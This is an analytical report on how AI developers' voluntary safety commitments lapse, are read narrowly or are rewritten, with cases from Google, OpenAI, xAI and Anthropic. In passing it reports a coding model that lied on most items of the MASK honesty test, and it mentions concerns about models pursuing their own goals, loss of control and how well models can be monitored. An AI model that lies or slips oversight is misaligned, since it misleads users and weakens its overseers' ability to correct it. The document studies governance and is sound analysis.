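Some commitments lapse because a person with authority decides to stop honouring them, and others because nobody makes sure that the promised thing happens. Naming a person responsible and setting a schedule may be enough to prevent this kind of neglect, but they will not stop a company that has decided to abandon a promise. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, since a board produces no minutes whether managers shut it down or everyone forgot to convene it. The best evidence that a lapse was deliberate is a refusal, a signature or a filing.

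### Google's external council

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight outsiders who would consider questions such as whether Google could morally use its AI to improve military drones. Google hoped to avoid another revolt like the one over its Pentagon drone project, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*.

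One member of Google's council was Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,300 people signed an open letter calling on Google to remove her, describing her views as "anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant". Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for this work. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it. A spokesperson said it could not function as Google had wanted, and that the company would "find different ways of getting outside opinions".

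Google openly ended the council rather than letting it lapse. The promise of outside advice survived, but it could easily lapse because Google no longer attached any members, powers or dates to it, so no one could ever point to a particular day on which Google had failed to find its "different ways" of getting that advice.

Google's reason for closing the council was believable, because a panel that staff rejected and members were leaving would have struggled to give useful advice. But seven members remained after Acquisti left. If Google had published a rule for replacing members and a minimum number needed to continue, it could have treated the dispute as a problem with one appointment. Without such a rule, closing the whole council was the easiest option. A rule for vacancies would not have settled whether James belonged on the council, but a requirement to consult staff before making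 appointments might have revealed the objections earlier.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how people could control a future AI system more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for almost every large experiment.

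Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

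According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the computing power, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even so, it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording allows several schedules. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year. The team should have had 20 units in its first year if the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, but only 5 if it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%. The source also mentioned a third possibility, 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The team would then have received only 1 or 2 units in the first year and between 14 and 17 in the last.

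If the New Yorker's percentages refer to the same pool of computing power, the team was exactly on schedule under the third reading. Few readers of the 2023 announcement would have understood it that way. The third reading also requires a very large allocation in the final year, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. The company could in theory still spend the remaining share on similar research before July 2027, but it had published no schedule that would let anyone check its progress.

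A shortage of chips explains only part of this. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount it owed stayed fixed while its total supply could grow, and the promise should have become easier to keep. Yet five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The sources said nobody left on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

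Both versions are bad for OpenAI. If the five sources are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing in the company and lapsed when he lost it. If the other source is right, OpenAI never implemented the promise.

If the sources are accurate, the refusals were deliberate, but that does not prove that anyone decided to abandon the promise. A manager choosing between a safety experiment and a product launch can refuse one request without thinking about a four-year total, and enough such refusals would have the same result as a decision to drop the promise. The anonymous accounts can't show whether OpenAI's leaders knew they were giving up on the 20%, though internal messages might.

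Outsiders learned about the shortfall only after the team had gone. Staff had good reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. If OpenAI had published the team's computing power each year, outsiders would have seen the shortfall without anyone risking their shares.

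OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment team's researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this explanation seriously but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Like Google when it moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind, OpenAI could argue that it helps to have these researchers close to the people building the models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote at the time that they wanted a very tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about much more powerful future models, which had been the team's subject.

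The dissolution of a team is weak evidence of a lapse on its own, but stronger evidence if the work can't be found elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 several more safety researchers had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. When the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion doesn't prove that nobody was doing the work. But if OpenAI had named someone to take over responsibility for the 20% promise from Sutskever and Leike, the representative could have named that person.

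### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. This is one of the easiest promises to check in AI governance, because it only requires seeing whether a company has published a document. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and keeps a list of the frameworks.

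In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six as having no framework.

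The count is generous to some of the twelve companies because publishing a document is only part of the promise. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, applied a higher standard in its own tracker. Most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a February press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Meta could therefore meet the deadline on METR's list but miss the promise on the Midas Project's, and both groups could be right.

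xAI shows why a deadline needs a description of the finished document. It published an eight-page draft in February 2025. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May that the company had missed its own deadline for a final version. A more complete framework followed in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, who describes the February draft as largely placeholders. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, its most advanced model. Nolan (2025) found that it came without a system card, although xAI said that it had carried out internal evaluations. The delay therefore meant that a leading model reached the public before xAI had finished the framework it had promised.

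xAI's lateness looks more like low priority than abandonment, since the company did eventually produce the framework and had updated it again by the end of 2025. The reasons for the six missing frameworks are harder to establish. Most of Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft two months before the company signed, and a company that no longer builds the most advanced models has little to write a framework about. 01.AI and MiniMax joined after the summit and so had less time. Mistral has neither excuse, as it signed at the start and kept releasing models. But without a statement from the company, an outsider can't tell whether Mistral decided against a framework or never got round to writing one.

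By July 2026 the gap between signatories had widened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Mistral last and moved xAI from fourth to seventh. Mistral's rank doesn't by itself prove that it still had no framework, and the position of the other five in 2026 is less clear. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These improvements came long after the Seoul deadline had passed without any penalty.

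### "Preview" and other narrow readings

A company can keep to the letter of a commitment without doing what readers thought it had promised. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google called the release a "preview" and published no model card with it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card followed three weeks later. Google said in May that a fuller technical report would come with the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June.

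At Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations took part in testing. The promise set no deadline for reporting after a release. If a preview does not count as a deployment, Google did not have to report in March and published its first card early. If deployment begins when the public can use a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was deployed for three weeks without a card and for about three months without the longer report.

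In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name everyone who had tested each model and when. They also objected that the model card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model.

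Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said outside testers, including the UK institute, rigorously checked its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This answered the lawmakers' question about who had tested the model, but the answer came five months after the release. Google did not say what it meant by deployment or when it would publish future reports.

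A preview that anyone can use exposes the public to much the same risks as a final version. Companies do have reasonable grounds for releasing a preview before a full report, since early users may find faults that internal testers missed, and the report could be out of date within weeks if the model is still changing. But Google could have published a short risk assessment on the first day and a longer one later. The lawmakers' definition would have required roughly that, and outsiders could have checked the date.

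Similar disputes have arisen over other words. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". It also defended its 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling the wording of its framework ambiguous.

Gallagher describes another dispute at Google, over a February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model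 card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. The size of the jump should have been enough to trigger new evaluations under the framework whichever model Deep Think ran on, though Google may well have done the extra tests before the launch. A threshold stated in percentage points would have left less room for dispute.

A commitment with a precise numerical limit can still fail if it leaves room to argue about which models it covers. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes to be true. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be higher with such models, since they act on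 their own for longer.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has said these readings are tempting because a company is under great pressure to decide that its model has not passed a threshold if passing it would force the company to slow down. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. A narrow reading can be sincere. The best evidence is whether the company published it before it had a product to release, since an exemption that first appears on release day looks much more like an excuse.

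### xAI's legal status and its merger

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

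xAI's status as a public benefit corporation lasted about a year. The company ended it in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on state records. xAI did not announce the change, and a year later Fortune (2025) still named it beside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen this legal form. The public record was accurate throughout, but reporters had no particular reason to look up a Nevada filing unless they were looking for xAI's yearly impact report.

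Ending a legal status requires a filing, so neglect can't explain this case. It is less clear why xAI didn't announce the change. It may have wanted to avoid comparison with OpenAI, which Musk was accusing of abandoning its public mission, or it may have seen no need to announce a private company's paperwork. The practical loss was limited because this legal form constrains directors so little. Losing the yearly outside assessment probably mattered more.

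In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). By then SpaceX had sold shares to the public and bought Cursor, a coding start-up that helped train Grok 4.5 (Axios, *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, 2026).

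The merger did not cancel xAI's promises. The Grok 4.5 model card describes SpaceXAI as only a trading name of XAI LLC, so a legal entity with the old name still exists and can be held to what it signed. But those promises don't normally extend to its new parent, SpaceX, or to SpaceX's other companies. xAI's safety framework, last updated five weeks before the deal, covers "xAI's AI models, such as Grok" (xAI, 2025). If Cursor released a powerful model under its own name, SpaceX could argue that the framework did not apply.

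The company's publications also changed, though not immediately. Two months after the merger, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still assessed the model's safety, with sections on malicious use and loss of control. It also reported tests, run under the framework, for dangerous knowledge of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In July, SpaceXAI said the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities so that users could see where it was most useful.

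This does not prove that the company stopped testing for danger, since it could report those results elsewhere. The merger may not be the cause either, because the April card came after it and still put safety first. The company has also continued to make promises, including the White House accord of September 2026. Still, the change is a reason to ask SpaceX whether it has adopted xAI's framework. A clause requiring any buyer to adopt the framework in writing would have settled the question in February.

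Another company can also disable a promise without buying the developer. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had made this clause a main demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Amodei found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival. The charter's text did not change, but OpenAI could no longer carry out the most drastic form of the promise, a merger, without Microsoft's consent. To guard against this, a developer would have to promise not to sign agreements that conflict with the commitment, and to disclose any it had already signed.

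### A test for any commitment

Six questions can show how easily a commitment could lapse:

- Which named person or post is responsible for it?
- How much money, staff time or computing power comes with it, and how does the company calculate the amount?
- By what date must each part be done?
- What event triggers the duty, and can an outsider see that the event has happened?
- What will the company publish, and how often, to show that it is keeping the commitment?
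- What happens if a seat or post falls vacant, the team closes or the company changes hands?

OpenAI's promise of computing power did well on the first question because Sutskever and Leike clearly led the effort. The promise specified a percentage and an end date, but no yearly amounts, and there was no agreed way to calculate the percentage. OpenAI published no figures and had no known rule for what would happen if both leaders left.

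A stronger version could have read: "In each of the next four years, the head of alignment research will control at least 5% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI will measure this by the work the chips can do and publish the figure every July. If the post is empty for more than 30 days, or the team closes, the board will publicly name a new owner within a month." OpenAI could still have broken this promise, but the public would have known in July 2024 if it had not published the first figure. Measuring the work the chips can do would also have stopped the company from meeting its target with a large number of old chips.

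## When a developer rewrites its own commitments

Some developers drop a commitment openly by publishing a new text instead of letting it lapse. Google did this when it rewrote its AI Principles in 2025. Anthropic has done it more often, amending its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times by July 2026.

### The first two versions

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped protective measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As its models gained more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to move up to a level with stronger protection against misuse and theft. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's measures in place in time. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public promise "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

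The promise had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. This exception is very unlikely to have covered a product launch by Google or OpenAI.

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic widened this escape clause to cover any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protections. If Anthropic used the clause, it would also have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. An ordinary competitor moving quickly could have triggered the wider clause, even without an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a commitment not to train or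 deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought the pause was unconditional.

Anthropic also used version 2.0 to change some requirements it had missed. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found several instances where it had not followed the text exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities from some tests, and designed the tests in one area without the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

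The breaches were small, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic disclosed them. Its reasons for the changes were also plausible, since a three-month cycle had led teams to test often rather than well. But in both cases Anthropic changed the rule to fit its conduct. When a company relaxes a requirement soon after missing it, readers have good reason to ask whether it would have found the same fault if it had met the requirement.

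The two revisions in 2025 were shorter, but each loosened a commitment. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level it was about to apply for the first time. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the revision exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the weapons risks it was guarding against were more likely to come from many users jailbreaking a model (getting round its safeguards) than from a few employees stealing it.

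Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections into effect later that month. Karnofsky, who now works on the policy at Anthropic, has since written that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required it. The amendment probably made the text match what the company could do.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

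On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the wording on four subjects.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own |
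| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer is about to pass a threshold without "equivalent" ones | Anthropic will adopt the stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
| AI that does AI research | First threshold: a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Single threshold: a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
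| Future safeguards | Required standards for higher levels of capability | A roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause and its duty to unilaterally reach higher levels of security. One of these levels was roughly equivalent to Security Level 4 on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. It now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories and removed a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. As Williams and Freund note, the policy gives no explanation. The July 2026 version still has no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic may deal with them in other documents.

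The company kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include AI classifiers that screen for requests about chemical and biological weapons. The amendment therefore weakened only promises about future models.

The main addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and it must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create most of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade its progress towards the roadmap's goals.

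The treatment of uncertainty also changed, which may matter as much as the missing pause. Under version 2, Anthropic could honestly use the escape clause only if it concluded that a competitor lacked equivalent protections, so uncertainty about a competitor's safeguards favoured a pause. Under version 3, that uncertainty favours going ahead, because Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors are operating safely. Anthropic accepts in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

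### Four more amendments by July

Anthropic amended the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The April changes mostly strengthened or clarified it. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's July changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) were mixed. The company must disclose when it has redacted a public report, but it now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Still, the change means fewer people could notice if a public report was misleading.

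Anthropic has also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice since February. It is now the most important threshold in the policy, because the remaining duties to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review apply only to models that cross it. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace it sustained without significant AI help, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. AI making research much faster would not count if other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

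This definition may soon matter. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that AI was probably much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is close to the policy's test, but METR looked at a narrower range of abilities and compared the pace with a year when AI was already helping. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met.

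Anthropic faces few procedural obstacles to amending its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Its website lists marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, the largest rewrite. A 60-day notice period, and a rule that looser terms do not apply to models already in training, would make it harder to amend the policy for the sake of one release.

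### Karnofsky's case for the revision

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and wrote a long defence of it in a personal capacity. He says he never meant this kind of policy to make one company stop while others carried on. In his view, several companies just behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. The cautious company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the public would be no safer. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive made the same point to TIME, asking what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

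Karnofsky's argument depends on how long the pause would have lasted. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. A company might keep its position through a pause of a few weeks, but probably not through one of several years.

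He also argues that strict thresholds give a company an incentive not to declare that it has crossed them, the same incentive that makes narrow readings tempting. He wanted to reduce that incentive by removing the duty to pause.

Anthropic's statements support him. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If Anthropic had judged otherwise, the old policy would have required it to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

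Supporters of a pause might argue that stopping would alarm governments into acting, but a company that stopped development on inconclusive evidence might look foolish and make the next warning less credible. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

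Karnofsky thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for weapons work, a change that required cooperation from teams with other priorities. The goals for the higher levels were too remote to have that effect. He also concedes that Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself to pause.

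### The case against

A promise to pause cannot stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do if the company can withdraw the promise when the time to pause approaches. Critics can point out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause within two weeks of saying that it could barely rule out crossing a threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to one model. But he also argued against waiting until the last possible moment, partly because he thought that moment might come soon. In doing so, he came close to conceding that Anthropic removed the promise because it was about to have an effect.

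By then the company had already benefited from its reputation for caution. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Some of them may have had the pause in mind. A company that makes a demanding promise early and drops it later can keep the staff it attracted in the meantime. Williams and Freund report that some people now trust Anthropic's other commitments less for this reason.

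Critics also fear that other developers will follow Anthropic in dropping commitments. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", depends on competitors imitating its good practices. Many of them modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may find it easier to drop a promise after Anthropic has called its own unrealistic. Karnofsky replies that no leading company would have paused for long because of such a policy, and that it is better to admit this now. If he is right, the damage would be limited, but a company that only half believes in its promise may still spend more on safeguards to avoid having to break it.

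Anthropic could have kept the old text and later invoked its escape clause. Karnofsky opposed this because he expected little public reaction, which would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. But openly invoking the clause would have given reporters and legislators a specific day on which Anthropic admitted it was proceeding without safeguards it had thought necessary. Under version 3, a similar admission would appear in a Risk Report, and Williams and Freund doubt that it would cause the same reaction.

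They disliked the amendment at first, mainly because of the pause, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and obeyed it, and keeping the promise but using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and add the Risk Reports and the roadmap, but that the final result depends on how well Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

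They also think Anthropic could have promised more. It could have committed to a minimum budget or staffing level for the roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. It could also have campaigned harder for regulation, if it believes that companies can't solve the problem alone. Anthropic currently sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

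Karnofsky's argument is strong against an open-ended pause that might last for years, but it is a weaker reason for having no fixed pause at all in the cases Anthropic thinks most likely. The company could have promised to stop for up to three months after crossing a threshold and to publish what it did in that time. This limited promise would have weakened its position much less than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic kept it.

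### OpenAI's adjustment clause and the "Critical" level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has an escape clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

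These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's version 2, which would have let Anthropic act on a forecast of what a competitor was about to do. The test of overall risk is the weak point, because once a dangerous model is on the market, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk, and each later company can make the same argument.

The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. At "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule was OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's pause, and OpenAI had to apply it in 2026.

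OpenAI first warned that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused the model about a month before release because Astra had triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level for any of the company's models. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

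OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that it went first to selected organisations in a form limited to defensive work, and that OpenAI planned to open the more advanced cyber functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. By 8 September Astra was rolling out in ChatGPT, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). In November OpenAI introduced a specialised model for trusted defenders (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). It also released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the main model that also reached the Critical level.

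Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the model's release, limited what the public could do with it and published a long account of its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how well people can monitor it. OpenAI justified the release by citing stronger safeguards, so it didn't need the adjustment clause.

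OpenAI appears to have followed its framework, but the framework let OpenAI make the hardest decision, which was whether its own safeguards were adequate. The duty to halt development lasted only until the company specified safeguards and declared them adequate, which it did within weeks, with a major product waiting. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but the public would have had better grounds for believing so if an outside body had been required to agree before development resumed.

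### When it pays to break a promise

A simple inequality shows why commitments give way. A company gains by breaking a promise when

G > p × (L + R)

G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, such as the profit from an earlier launch, and p is the chance that others detect the breach. If they do, L is the legal cost and R is the loss of trust and business. For most voluntary commitments L is close to zero, so the expected loss from a breach depends almost entirely on p and R.

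The gain from breaking a promise also tends to grow over time. When a company promises to pause at some distant level of capability, it has no model at that level yet, so it gives up nothing, while staff and customers may reward it immediately. Years later, G may be a whole generation of products. Unless p, L or R has grown as well, the company will eventually do better by breaking the promise.

The next table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a company that would gain 400 by launching a model without the pause it promised. In the last two rows, p is 1 because the company acts in public.

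| What the company does | p | L | R | p × (L + R) | Does a gain of 400 exceed the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the promise secretly, with weak outside checks | 0.3 | 100 | 900 | 300 | Yes |
| Breaks the promise secretly, with an auditor on site | 0.8 | 100 | 900 | 800 | No |
| Openly amends the promise | 1 | 0 | 350 | 350 | Yes |
| Openly uses an escape clause | 1 | 0 | 250 | 250 | Yes |

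An auditor makes the secret breach unprofitable, but the company still won't pause, because it can amend the commitment or use an escape clause at a lower cost. An escape clause lowers R because the company can point to a text that always allowed the exception. It also removes most of L, since there is no breach to punish. The strength of a promise therefore depends on the cheapest way out of it. In this example, better monitoring alone would replace a hidden breach with an open amendment. The public would be better off because it would know about the change, but the model would launch on the same day. Making the company pause would also require raising the cost of both the amendment and the escape clause above 400, for instance by requiring an outsider's consent.

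Nobody knows the real values for Anthropic, but the visible evidence suggests that it lost little business because of the February 2026 amendment. It listed its shares on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to ABC News. Investors might have paid more if Anthropic had kept the pause, or they might have paid less because the pause threatened its revenue.

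The inequality also leaves out what company leaders want for its own sake. If they fear that a rushed model could cause a disaster, G shrinks and can become negative, in which case they will hold the model back even without a promise.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

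Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

No known commitment in the policy required the delay, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise to pause by starting in November. If the delay was real, its leaders must have thought that waiting was better for the company, or for the world, than going ahead on time. They may simply have been worried. In September, Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. The essay also gave Anthropic a reputational reason to act, because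 its chief executive would invite ridicule if he called for a slowdown and then changed nothing.

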